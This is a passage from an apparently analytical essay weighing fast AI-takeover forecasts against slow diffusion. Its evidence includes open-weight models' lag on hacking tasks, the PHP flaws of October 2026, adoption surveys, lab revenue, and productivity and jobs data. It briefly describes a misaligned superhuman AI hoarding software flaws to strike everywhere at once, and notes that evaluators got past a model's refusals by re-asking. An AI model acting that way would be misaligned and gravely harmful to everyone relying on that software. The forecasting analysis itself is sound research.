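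The lag between a company's internal models and the ones it has released is the hardest to see. Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, and the company revealed it on 7 April, 42 days later. If scores rise 15 points a year, that delay is worth only 1.7 points, or 3.5 if they rise 30. But if a similar delay applied to Fable 5.1, an open-weight model 64 days behind the public frontier was 106 days behind what Anthropic's staff were using.

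Outsiders usually learn such dates late, if at all. METR reviewed the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models, but that review covered only one company for eleven weeks. Two companies whose public models seem equally capable could have unreleased models that are months apart. If the delay before release grew from six weeks to six months, that would fit *AI 2027*, in which OpenBrain keeps its best models for its own research. But a company might also hold a model back because it had failed safety tests or was too expensive to serve.

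The leading lab can also lose its lead suddenly if someone steals its model weights. The AI Futures Project had expected the leading company's security to be good enough by mid-2026 to keep out criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees. It now doubts that Anthropic and OpenAI have reached that level, because neither is yet secure against current AI agents, though it says the weights themselves may be better protected.

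### How soon attackers get the same hacking skills

Computer security is the best place to test whether defenders keep up with attackers, because both already use AI there. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats the time open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones as time for defenders to prepare. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as the best closed models of four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

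The simulated network had no defenders, so these results don't show that GLM-5.2 could break into a well-guarded company. But refusals and cost would do little to stop someone from trying with an open-weight model. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, occasionally refused a task, and AISI got past the refusals by asking again. One attempt at the network cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for the closed models.

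Later evidence doesn't show the lag shrinking further. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that GLM-5.3 was 6–7 months behind on its index of hacking ability. AISI and Epoch AI both found larger lags in hacking than Raschka found in general ability, at least at the upper end of their ranges.

Lyptus Research estimates that the time horizon for offensive hacking tasks has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and that open models trail closed ones by 5.7 months too, The Decoder reports. If so, an attacker with an open model can handle tasks about half as long as those the best closed model can handle. That ratio would stay the same as both models improved, but the attacker would be able to handle increasingly long tasks.

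People who favour open release reply that defenders can use open models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face, which hosts such models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, thinks this is overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

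### The PHP flaws of October 2026

A flaw in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, tested in practice whether defenders keep up. If a request hit PHP's memory limit at the wrong moment, PHP could leave half-finished internal data behind and later treat it as valid. An attacker could use this to run code on the server without logging in. The details come mainly from The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026).

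A PHP developer noticed the first signs of this flaw in 2024. Nobody knew how to exploit it, every proposed fix had drawbacks, and work on it stalled for months, which the foundation calls a "structural failure". On 30 July 2026 the security firm Calif began an AI-assisted audit under an OpenAI programme. It reported a working attack on 11 August, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying flaw that day. PHP released fixes for this flaw and a related one on 21 October.

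So the auditors needed 12 days to find the attack, and the defenders needed another 71 to fix the flaw and coordinate the release. AI helps PHP's security team check reports, but people make every decision and work on every patch. AI has also added to the team's workload. Between July and mid-October the team disclosed 15 flaws, but it had to sort through over 100 other reports that were mistaken, repeated a known flaw or described something nobody could reproduce.

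OpenAI says frontier AI found the PHP flaws before attackers did, according to Constantin (2026) in *PHP2Shell*. But that lead ended before the flaws were fixed. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempted attack on 17 October, four days before the patches. Details leaked publicly on 20 October. In *PHP had a rough week for security*, Whittaker (2026) argues that the early attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves.

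The wave of break-ins many people feared did not follow. *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026), by the security company CrowdSec, counts 1,187 internet addresses that tried the attack on CrowdSec's network in five days. Half of them sent a single request, although known versions of the attack need several, and only 24 sent ten or more to the same sensor. CrowdSec knew of no publicly confirmed break-in. By 26 October, attacks had succeeded against a researcher's decoy servers, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*.

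Defence was still disruptive. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on the day of the release, and some Japanese banks went offline too. On 23 November, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) described a new flaw that reopened the same route. PHP versions 8.1 and older will never get an official fix, according to Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker*.

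### When the fix helps the attacker

Developers of open-source software publish their security fixes, and an attacker can use a fix to locate the flaw it repairs. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox fixes into working attacks before users received the update. The attacks worked on six releases, needed only one click from the victim and cost roughly $1,000 each.

This weakens the case for treating the lag as preparation time. Six months is much longer than the 71 days PHP needed, so defenders with the best closed models can in principle find and fix a flaw before open models can find it. But GLM-5.3's result suggests that once the fix is public, a model half a year behind the frontier is good enough to turn it into an attack. Users then have to install the update before an attacker does this, which makes PHP especially vulnerable. A browser can update itself within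 days, but a PHP fix takes longer to reach servers, as Volker Dusch of the PHP Foundation explained to Barnes (2026) in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*.

### Why one averted crisis is weak evidence

The PHP episode went well partly because the flaws were hard to exploit. CrowdSec attributes the lack of mass attacks to the lack of public attack code that worked reliably on a default installation. React2Shell, an earlier flaw in other software, was easier to exploit, and the number of addresses attacking it grew 27-fold between the second and sixth days. Whittaker credits the secrecy that let the biggest web hosts patch early, but also thinks "we got lucky". In December, *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) asked whether the emergency had been real. If it wasn't, the episode tested the defenders very little.

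When most flaws pass without disaster, one disaster is stronger evidence about whether defenders are keeping up with AI than one averted crisis. Suppose, for illustration, that a flaw like this has a 90% chance of passing without mass break-ins if defenders are keeping up, and a 60% chance if they are falling behind. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, so a reader who started at 50% should now give 60% to the view that defenders are keeping up. Mass break-ins would have had a ratio of 0.25 (10% against 40%) and cut the reader's figure to 20%. Raising it from 50% to 88% would take five independent averted crises.

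The attackers were also people, as far as anyone knows, and many were only scanning for an easy target. A misaligned superhuman AI could find several flaws, keep them secret and use them all at once. The PHP case is relevant to that scenario mainly because a flaw in software used by 70% of websites went unfixed for over a decade. Other such flaws probably remain, and Buterin's defence works only if an attacker can't hack everyone at the same time.

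### Trends that would move each side by 2028

The thresholds are rough. The first two rows are about whether one company's AI could act alone, and the others are about whether defenders could cope with many capable attackers.

| Trend by the end of 2028 | Makes a takeover more plausible | Favours effective defence |
|---|---|---|
| Lead of the top company over the next | More than six months and still growing | The lead keeps changing hands |
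| Delay between internal use and release | Six months or more | About six weeks |
| Time from report to fix in widely used software | Still two months or more | Less than two weeks |
| Time for most users to install a fix | Longer than AI needs to turn it into an attack | Shorter |
| Serious flaws that AI finds | Repeated mass break-ins | Several more without mass break-ins |

The table omits a short open-weight lag because it both helps and hurts defenders. It gives more of them a strong AI but leaves them less time to prepare. It would favour defence only if fixes also reached users faster.

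Kokotajlo thinks a close race removes only one obstacle to a successful defence, because all the close competitors might be misaligned. A widening lead would be stronger evidence for the fast-takeover side, especially if the leader's computing power had grown no faster than its rivals'. The most likely explanation would then be that the leader's AI was helping it build better AI, a feedback loop that slow-diffusion forecasters doubt.

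The slow-diffusion forecast implies that ordinary organisations will be slow to repair their systems, whether or not the race between labs is close. If hospitals, councils and small firms began installing fixes within a day or two because AI did the work, that would help defenders and count against the forecast. PHP's 71 days and its unfixable old versions are much closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Repeated mass break-ins would be harder to reconcile with their view, because they rely on ordinary security measures to keep capable AI from gaining power.

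## Adoption, usage and revenue

In late 2025, three American surveys found that about 18% of firms used AI, 41% of workers used generative AI in their jobs, and 78% of the workforce worked for firms that used AI somewhere. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, attributes most of the gap to differences in what the surveys count, so all three figures could be right. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of all firms but employ only 27% of workers, and large firms adopt AI sooner. The share of firms that use AI is therefore much lower than the share of workers those firms employ.

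Adoption also happens in stages. People get access to AI, then use it occasionally, then intensively, and eventually their organisation may rearrange its work around it. The slow-diffusion forecast is mainly about the last stage. The polling firm Gallup asks American employees about all four, and the table combines figures from Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* with earlier ones from two reports by its researcher Andy Kemp, *AI Use at Work Rises* and *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*.

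| Level | Share of US employees who say that | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Their organisation has integrated AI tools | 41%, early 2026 | 49%, August 2026 |
| Occasional use | They use AI at work at least a few times a year | 45%, August 2025 | 53%, August 2026 |
| Regular use | They use it at least a few times a week | 23%, August 2025 | 32%, August 2026 |
| Intensive use | They use it daily | 10%, August 2025 | 16%, August 2026 |
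| Reorganised work | They strongly agree that AI has transformed how their organisation works (asked only where it has AI) | – | 14%, May 2026 |

How fast AI appears to be spreading depends on whether one looks at daily or occasional use, and on whether one measures growth in percent or in percentage points. Daily use grew by 60% in a year and occasional use by only 18%, but occasional use gained 8 percentage points and daily use 6. Daily use will reach 28% in August 2028 if it keeps gaining 6 points a year, or 41% if it keeps growing by 60% a year. By contrast, in the survey of workers that Allen cites, daily use and use of any kind grew at about the same rate in the year to November 2025, each by a little under a third.

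Reorganised work is much rarer. In the second quarter of 2026, about 47% of employees said their organisation had AI. Of those, 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed work there, which is about 7% of all employees. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that frequent users say they spend less time searching and writing, but most report no change in how much they collaborate. This resembles Narayanan's example of factories that changed only the motor.

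### The comparison with personal computers

In 2024 the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that about 40% of American adults were using generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product. Personal computers had reached 20% after three years. Many people took the comparison as proof that AI was spreading unusually fast.

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor objected to the comparison between AI and computer adoption because it counts someone who asks a chatbot one question a month the same as someone who worked at a computer all day. Most people used AI so rarely that it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Buying a computer also showed a much stronger commitment, because computers were expensive and anyone with a browser could try a chatbot for free. They argued that AI might even have spread more slowly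 than the computer did, if measured by hours of use.

The objection was still reasonable at the end of 2025. In an Atlanta Fed survey, 35% of executives said they used AI for up to an hour a week, and another 29% said one to five hours. But hours of use are becoming a worse measure as agents improve. Someone who spends ten minutes instructing an agent may start a day's worth of work, yet a survey of hours would count them as a light user. The share of a firm's work that AI completes would be a fairer measure, though it is much harder for an employee to estimate.

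### What firms do with AI

Until November 2025, the US Census Bureau asked businesses only whether they used AI in "producing goods or services". It now asks whether they use AI in any of their "business functions". Allen found that the new wording raised reported use by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing, so a chart that joins the two series shows a false jump in adoption.

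With the new wording, the share of businesses using AI was about 18% at the end of 2025. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported in December 2026 that it had reached 25.0%. At that rate, about 39% of businesses would use AI by the end of 2028. Businesses expect the share to reach 28.2% within six months. In 2023 they overestimated how fast adoption would grow, according to a government working paper described by TechInformed, but the latest figure is 2.3 points above what they predicted six months earlier. Adoption has therefore gone from slower than businesses expected to slightly faster, which is mild evidence against the slow-diffusion forecast.

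Most of these firms use AI lightly. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a 2026 Census working paper, found that 57% of firms with AI used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Two-thirds used it only to help workers with tasks, not to take over any tasks.

For *The state of AI in 2026*, the consulting firm McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,719 people in May and June, over a third of them at companies with at least $1 billion in revenue. The share scaling AI across their organisation had risen from 38% to 44% in a year, but the share who credited AI with any contribution to operating profit was about the same, at 37%. AI's contribution could still have grown at organisations that already profited from it, but the share who attributed at least 5% of profit to AI and called its value significant was also flat, at 6%.

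Nearly three-quarters of that successful 6% said they had fundamentally redesigned their workflows, compared with a quarter of the others. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account, in which large gains come only after reorganisation. But it is weak evidence that redesigning workflows caused the success, because the group contains just 92 respondents and well-run firms may be better at both redesigning work and making money.

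AI companies can observe use directly. The Anthropic Economic Index sorts samples of conversations with Claude by task. In its September 2025 report, Anthropic classed 77% of business use through its developer interface as automation, meaning that Claude did the task instead of working through it with a person. The figure was about half on the Claude website. Anthropic counts uses and the Census counts firms, so these figures need not conflict with the Census finding that two-thirds of firms use AI only to assist workers. In Anthropic's data, one software company that sends Claude a million requests a day outweighs thousands of small firms that send it a few. The index is therefore good evidence that customers delegate tasks, but very weak evidence of how many do.

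### Revenue at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's revenue has grown far faster than any of these adoption figures. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports, citing the company's amended share-sale filing, that revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. It was $11.6 billion in the previous quarter and $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025.

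Older figures are mostly "run rates", which companies typically calculate by multiplying the latest month's revenue by 12 (Willison, 2026). Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* lists Anthropic's run rate as $87 million in January 2024, $1 billion in December 2024, $9 billion at the end of 2025 and $47 billion in May 2026. OpenAI started from a higher base and has grown more slowly. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in January 2026 that annualised revenue had passed $20 billion in 2025, up from $6 billion in 2024.

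Most of Anthropic's growth seems to come from customers it already had. Sacra, an investment research firm, puts its net revenue retention at about 900%, meaning existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year before. Total revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was 13 times that of the same period in 2025. If the retention figure covers all customers over the same period, about 70% of the revenue came from customers already paying a year earlier. So revenue can grow 13-fold in a year when the share of businesses using AI rises by only a few points.

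Revenue is growing faster than *AI 2027* predicted. In the scenario, OpenBrain earns $35 billion in 2026, while Anthropic earned $33.2 billion in the first nine months of that year. Yet the scenario's authors estimate that measured progress has been roughly 70–90% as fast as the scenario, which suggests that revenue does not closely follow capability.

### How the AI Futures Project forecasts from revenue

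The AI Futures Project uses revenue as one of three ways to date the Automated Coder (AC). It fits a curve to the leading developer's annualised revenue and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI):

revenue = revenue today × 10^(ECI points gained / 15)

The forecasters then guess how much a company would be earning when it first has an AC, and use that figure to estimate the ECI score and the date. If ECI scores rise 15 points a year, the formula gives tenfold revenue growth every year. The forecasters expect revenue growth to slow, and use a median of five- to sevenfold a year. If scores still rose 15 points a year, each tenfold rise in revenue would take 18 to 21 points instead of 15.

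The exact revenue they choose as the threshold for an AC has a fairly small effect on when they forecast it. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue is about $68 billion at an annual rate. If it grew sixfold a year, it would reach $300 billion in 10 months and $1 trillion in 18, so choosing the higher threshold would delay the AC by eight months. If revenue tripled each year, as Dean assumed for *AI 2027*, reaching those levels would take 16 and 29 months.

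| Growth per year | Third quarter of 2026, annualised | Third quarter of 2027 | Third quarter of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold, the past trend | $68 billion | $680 billion | $6.8 trillion |
| 6-fold, the middle of the project's range | $68 billion | $410 billion | $2.4 trillion |
| 4.7-fold, the latest quarter's rate | $68 billion | $320 billion | $1.5 trillion |
| 3-fold, Dean's assumption | $68 billion | $200 billion | $610 billion |

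The US economy produces about $33 trillion a year, so the past trend can't last until 2028 unless AI has transformed a large part of that economy by then. Anthropic also expects slower growth. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) quotes the company's warning to investors that "we cannot assure you that it will continue to grow at all".

The link between revenue and the ECI is also weaker than the formula implies. Both rose steadily for about three years, and any two quantities that rise steadily together will fit a curve like this, whether or not one causes the other. OpenAI's models were about as capable as Anthropic's in 2025, but its revenue roughly tripled while Anthropic's grew ninefold. The formula also fits the latest quarters poorly. Anthropic's revenue grew 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and 47% in the third. The formula implies that its models improved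 by 5.8 points in the spring and only 2.5 in the summer, but METR's assessment, which ran until late October, found that progress had sped up.

Price cuts explain little of that slowdown. Nolan reports that lower prices and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million between the two quarters. Without them, revenue would have grown by 52% instead of 47%, assuming the same usage. Over several years prices could matter much more, because a company that halves its prices has to sell twice as much work to earn the same amount.

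Computing capacity probably matters more. Anthropic can sell only as much AI as it has chips to run, and in the third quarter it was so short of them that it spent $5 billion on short-term computing contracts, at much higher prices than its long-term ones. Its spending on computing and other infrastructure rose 4.8-fold in a year. If sales grow in step with that spending, the extra capacity accounts for more than half of the 12-fold rise in revenue, measured on a logarithmic scale. The rest could come from better models, higher margins, or a larger share of the chips going to customers. The AI Futures Project says its curve leaves out the last two. Demand also drives capacity, since Anthropic would be unlikely to have rented chips at those prices without customers waiting for them.

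Coding is a large part of what Anthropic sells. The AI Futures Project reported that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, passed $2.5 billion in annualised revenue in early February 2026, when Anthropic's total was $14 billion. That is 18%, and coding's full share is higher because makers of other coding tools also pay for Claude. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) warns investors that this dependence is a risk if demand for coding levels off. The concentration makes Anthropic's revenue more useful for forecasting automated coding, but a poor guide to whether AI is close to doing law, medicine or management.

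### Patterns that would separate the forecasts

Fast revenue growth is compatible with both forecasts. The fast forecast requires it to pay for datacentres, while those who expect slow diffusion can explain it as a few industries buying a lot of a useful product, as they did with earlier technologies. Suppose the leading AI company's revenue has an 80% chance of at least tripling in 2027 if the fast forecast is right, and a 65% chance if the slow one is. A reader who gave the fast forecast a 25% probability would then raise it to only 29% after seeing revenue triple.

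A slowdown in revenue growth is just as ambiguous. Dean expects the leading company to move computing power from customers to research during 2027, so its sales could level off because a takeoff had begun. To interpret flat revenue, outsiders would need to know whether the company had spare chips.

The source of revenue is more informative. If hospitals, insurers and law firms came to spend as much on AI as software companies do, AI would evidently be useful well beyond coding. That bears on the step from the Superhuman AI Researcher to Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which Tadepalli and others doubt. Anthropic's filing shows that its five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of nine-month revenue, but a breakdown by industry would be far more useful.

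Another sign of real change would be daily users outnumbering occasional ones. According to Gallup, 16% of employees used AI daily in August 2026 and 37% used it less often. If both figures keep growing at their recent percentage rates, daily users will be the majority of users by August 2028, but if both keep gaining the same number of points, daily users will be about 40% of users. Differences between industries also matter, since daily use was already 44% in technology but between 8% and 17% in seven of the ten industries Gallup tracks.

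The best evidence would be firms handing whole processes to AI agents, such as an insurance claim from first report to payment. In McKinsey's survey, at most about 12% of respondents were scaling agents in any one business function. Among companies with at least $1 billion in revenue, the share scaling agents in at least one function rose from 27% to 40% in a year, while among smaller companies it stayed at 22%. Companies that are scaling agents may still have a person approve every result, so a survey would need a separate question about human review.

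The slow-diffusion forecast would look wrong if, by the end of 2028, half of employees in most industries strongly agree that AI has transformed how their organisation works, and most firms with AI let it run at least one important process without routine review. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such changes to take decades. Daily use by most employees would be weaker evidence against them, because they could fairly say that firms had deployed AI without reorganising their work.

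Adoption figures are harder to use as evidence against the fast forecast, because its scenario needs few ordinary customers before superintelligence. But TED-AI could do almost any office job, and a firm could use it as a remote worker without redesigning anything. If, at the end of 2028, the leading companies sell their best models within weeks of finishing them, have spare chips, and still earn less than $150 billion a year each, mostly from software, it would be very hard to believe that any of them had TED-AI or was about to.

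## Productivity statistics and jobs

AI companies' revenue measures what customers pay for AI, but not what they gain from it. Any large gain should eventually raise labour productivity, which The FRED Blog's *Artificial intelligence and aggregate productivity* (2026) defines as real GDP divided by hours worked. If AI lets people do the same work in fewer hours, firms can produce more or employ fewer people, so the effect could also appear in jobs figures.

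### From time saved to growth

A rough estimate needs only the share of working hours that AI affects and the average share of that time it saves:

gain in output per hour = 1 / (1 − share of hours × saving) − 1

Suppose AI helps with tasks that take up 20% of working hours and cuts that time by a quarter. The same output then takes 5% fewer hours, so output per hour rises by 5.3%. If firms take four years to achieve this, productivity grows 1.3 percentage points a year faster. The inputs in the table are illustrative, and the formula assumes that people use the time they save productively.

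| Share of hours affected | Average saving | Total gain | Years it takes | Extra growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 1% | 4 | 0.25 points |
| 20% | 25% | 5% | 4 | 1.3 points |
| 40% | 75% | 43% | 20 | 1.8 points |
| 40% | 75% | 43% | 2 | 20 points |

The first two rows are close to published forecasts. According to BMO Economics, most private-sector economists expect generative AI to add 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth, while Anthropic estimated 1.8 points in November 2025 and lowered this to between 1.0 and 1.2 in early 2026.

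The last two rows describe equally capable AI that spreads at different speeds. Productivity statistics are therefore a good test of how fast AI spreads, but a poor test of how close a company is to superhuman AI.

### Why the gain may be late or hidden

In a 2021 paper, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argued that a major new technology can lower measured productivity before raising it, a pattern they called the productivity J-curve. Suppose a firm moves 5 of its 100 staff from serving customers to redesigning its work around AI. If sales fall by 5%, so does measured productivity, because the statistics count those five people's hours but not the value of the new design. If the redesign later lets 100 people do what 110 used to do, measured productivity rises 16% from its low point, although the true gain is 10%.

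According to The Decoder, Brynjolfsson argued in February 2026 that the US was moving from this investment phase into a "harvest phase". He put productivity growth in 2025 at about 2.7%, but the official annual average was first reported as 2.2% and later revised to 2.1%. The J-curve is a plausible explanation for slow early gains, but people can also use it to explain away almost any disappointing figure unless someone specifies when larger gains should appear.

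Investment in datacentres can instead make productivity look better than it is. Building one adds to GDP immediately, even if the AI it runs never proves useful, and takes few hours of work relative to its cost. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* cites an estimate by the Harvard economist Jason Furman that datacentres and related investment supplied about 90% of US growth in the first half of 2025. GDP subtracts imports, so buying foreign-made chips adds less to it than their full price.

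Economists try to correct for investment by using total factor productivity (TFP), which measures how efficiently an economy uses labour and capital together. New equipment can raise output per hour without raising TFP.

### The latest figures and their revisions

US labour productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Economists had expected 2.8%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* puts growth over the year to that quarter at only 2.1%, which is about the long-run average.

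Quarterly figures change a lot after publication. The estimates below come from The Standard's *US third quarter productivity rises at fastest pace in two years*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics, Used Car News' *Productivity Jumped in Q4* and its later *Productivity Increased in Q4*, Newsroom America, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *U.S. Nonfarm Productivity Jumped 3.6%, Well Above Forecasts* (2026).

| Quarter | Earlier estimate | Later estimate | Revision |
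|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | 3.3% | 4.1% | +0.8 |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 4.9% | 5.2% | +0.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.8% | 1.8% | −1.0 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 1.4% | 2.1% | +0.7 |

The average revision, ignoring its direction, was 0.7 points. That is more than twice the annual boost most private-sector economists expect from AI.

### Attempts to isolate AI's part

The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a statistical model and data to the end of 2025 to estimate the probability that the US has entered a lasting period of fast productivity growth. The estimate is 57% based on labour productivity and 21% based on total factor productivity (TFP). The gap suggests that workers have gained better equipment but the economy hasn't yet become much more efficient. With data only up to 1997, the model's results were also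 inconclusive about the 1990s boom, which was already under way.

*America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, is more sceptical. TFP, adjusted for how intensively firms use their staff and equipment, rose just 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while labour productivity rose about 2.5%. Since 2022, output has grown about as fast as before, while hours worked have grown much more slowly.

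Slower growth in hours could be a sign that AI is replacing labour, so CSIS also compared industries. None of six measures of exposure to AI predicted which industries held back hours after 2022. The number of surplus workers an industry had kept through 2021 was a better predictor. This is good evidence against a large effect from early AI, but the industry data on productivity end in 2024, before most of the progress in coding agents.

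*A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026) found a somewhat stronger link. Between late 2023 and mid-2025, an extra 10 percentage points of AI adoption in an industry was associated with about 2 percentage points more productivity growth a year. But adoption explained only about 3% of the differences in how much industries contributed to the national pickup. The four industries that contributed most, including information and professional services, had also led before the pandemic, so part of the link may exist because fast-growing industries adopt AI sooner.

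### Young workers in exposed occupations

The strongest evidence of an effect on jobs comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracked 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at firms that used the payroll company ADP from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorted occupations into five groups by how much of their work language models could in principle do.

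Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11% after November 2022 in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers had no comparable gap. The gap for young workers was 15% in July 2025 by the same method, so it has grown by four points in eleven months. Earlier versions of the study gave 13% and then 16%, but they used a different method.

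The gap opened mainly because employers hired fewer young people for these jobs, not because more of them left or lost their jobs. The falls were mostly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, and employment was flat or rising where they mainly use it as an aid. Other data also suggest that hiring slowed. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026) found that unemployment had risen more in exposed occupations because people took longer to find new jobs.

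It is less clear whether AI caused the gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment fell 18% in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed. The relative fall was 9% after they adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, and 8%, with a margin of error that included zero, after they also controlled for interest rates and remote work. Something other than AI may have hurt young graduates, or AI may be affecting graduate jobs in particular. Some of the divergence also began before ChatGPT's release, and the gap is smaller in national surveys.

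Even if AI caused all the missing jobs, its total effect on employment so far is small. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups in 2022. The missing jobs therefore come to about 1% of the sample's total employment, which grew by about 6%.

### Studies that find little or nothing

Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) looked at the whole workforce and found that the mix of occupations was changing slightly faster than in the past, but that this began before AI came into wide use at work. It found no visible relation between exposure to AI and changes in employment or unemployment. In early 2026 the lab still found that the picture "largely reflects stability, not major disruption", according to Fortune (2026). These findings are compatible with the payroll study, because the jobs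 missing among young workers are only about 1% of all employment and would hardly show in the mix of occupations.

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) poses a more direct challenge. It uses the government's monthly household survey to compare the summer of 2026 with earlier summers, when new graduates usually look for work. Recent graduates' unemployment did not spike, nor did it rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting those who wanted a job but were not searching did not change these results.

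Graduates who can't find work in one occupation may take a worse job in another, which would keep unemployment down. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, supports this explanation. It found that initial employment fell 5 percentage points and earnings fell 13% among graduates with the most exposed degrees, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors.

Researchers also disagree about pay. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) compared 321 occupations and found slower real wage growth where people use AI most, but no effect on employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment changed but base pay did not. The wage slowdown that Edlich and Slok found was largest among low-paid service workers, whose wages had risen unusually fast after the pandemic, so their wage growth might have slowed even without AI.

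Individual firms may be replacing labour even if total employment does not fall. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) found that the most exposed businesses replaced each dollar of labour with about three cents of AI, though it includes the caveat that this result does not measure total demand for workers. If that ratio were common, AI companies' revenue would greatly understate how much paid work AI does.

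### Why software engineers still have jobs

If AI's ability to do tasks were enough to eliminate a profession, software engineering should be among the first to disappear. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute its survival to the work that people still do, such as deciding what to build. Narayanan estimates that, because of this work, even instant coding would produce a gain of at most 50%.

The effect on jobs then depends on how much more software people want:

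change in jobs = growth in demand for software / growth in output per engineer

If output per engineer rises 1.5-fold and demand for software does too, employment stays the same. If demand rises only 1.2-fold, a fifth of the jobs disappear (1.2 / 1.5 = 0.8). Cheaper software might also raise demand so much that employment grows. The survival of engineering jobs is therefore weak evidence about how well AI can code.

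The same account could explain why beginners do worse, since they often write code to other people's specifications while experienced engineers do more of the deciding and checking. But the gap among young workers isn't confined to software, since it remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms and computer occupations.

This pattern fits both forecasts. *AI 2027* predicts turmoil in the market for junior software engineers in late 2026, and high pay for people who can manage teams of AIs. Narayanan expects jobs to change radically but says no milestone in a lab will suddenly put everyone out of work. Employment of experienced engineers is a better test, because if companies began to do without them too, AI would have taken over the deciding and checking that Narayanan expects people to keep.

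### How large a change would have to be

Suppose productivity growth typically differs from its average by one percentage point in any one year, and that the years are independent. A change of x points in the average would then take about (2 / x)² years to reach two standard errors, the usual threshold for detection. A boost of 0.25 points would take 64 years to detect, and a boost of 1.3 points would take about two and a half. A boost of 20 points would be obvious within a year. These estimates are too short because they treat the earlier average as known exactly. Detecting a change also wouldn't show that AI caused it.

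The thresholds below are rough guides for the end of 2028.

| Measure | Would fit both forecasts | Would count against slow diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity | Growth of 1–3% a year | At least 4% a year for two years after revisions, with TFP also growing fast |
| Gap for young workers in exposed occupations | About 30%, if it keeps widening at the recent rate | A similar gap among workers over 30 |
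| Experienced workers in the most exposed occupations | Little or no gap | A 10% shortfall that opens within two years |

A 10% shortfall among experienced workers would be well outside the payroll study's margin of error of about 6 points either way. Slower hiring alone would probably not produce a shortfall that large, so layoffs should rise too. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* updates the payroll figures, and *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) follows job losses through unemployment insurance claims. Both could show broad displacement well before the productivity statistics do. A recession could also raise layoffs, so job losses would point to AI only if they were much larger in exposed occupations than elsewhere.

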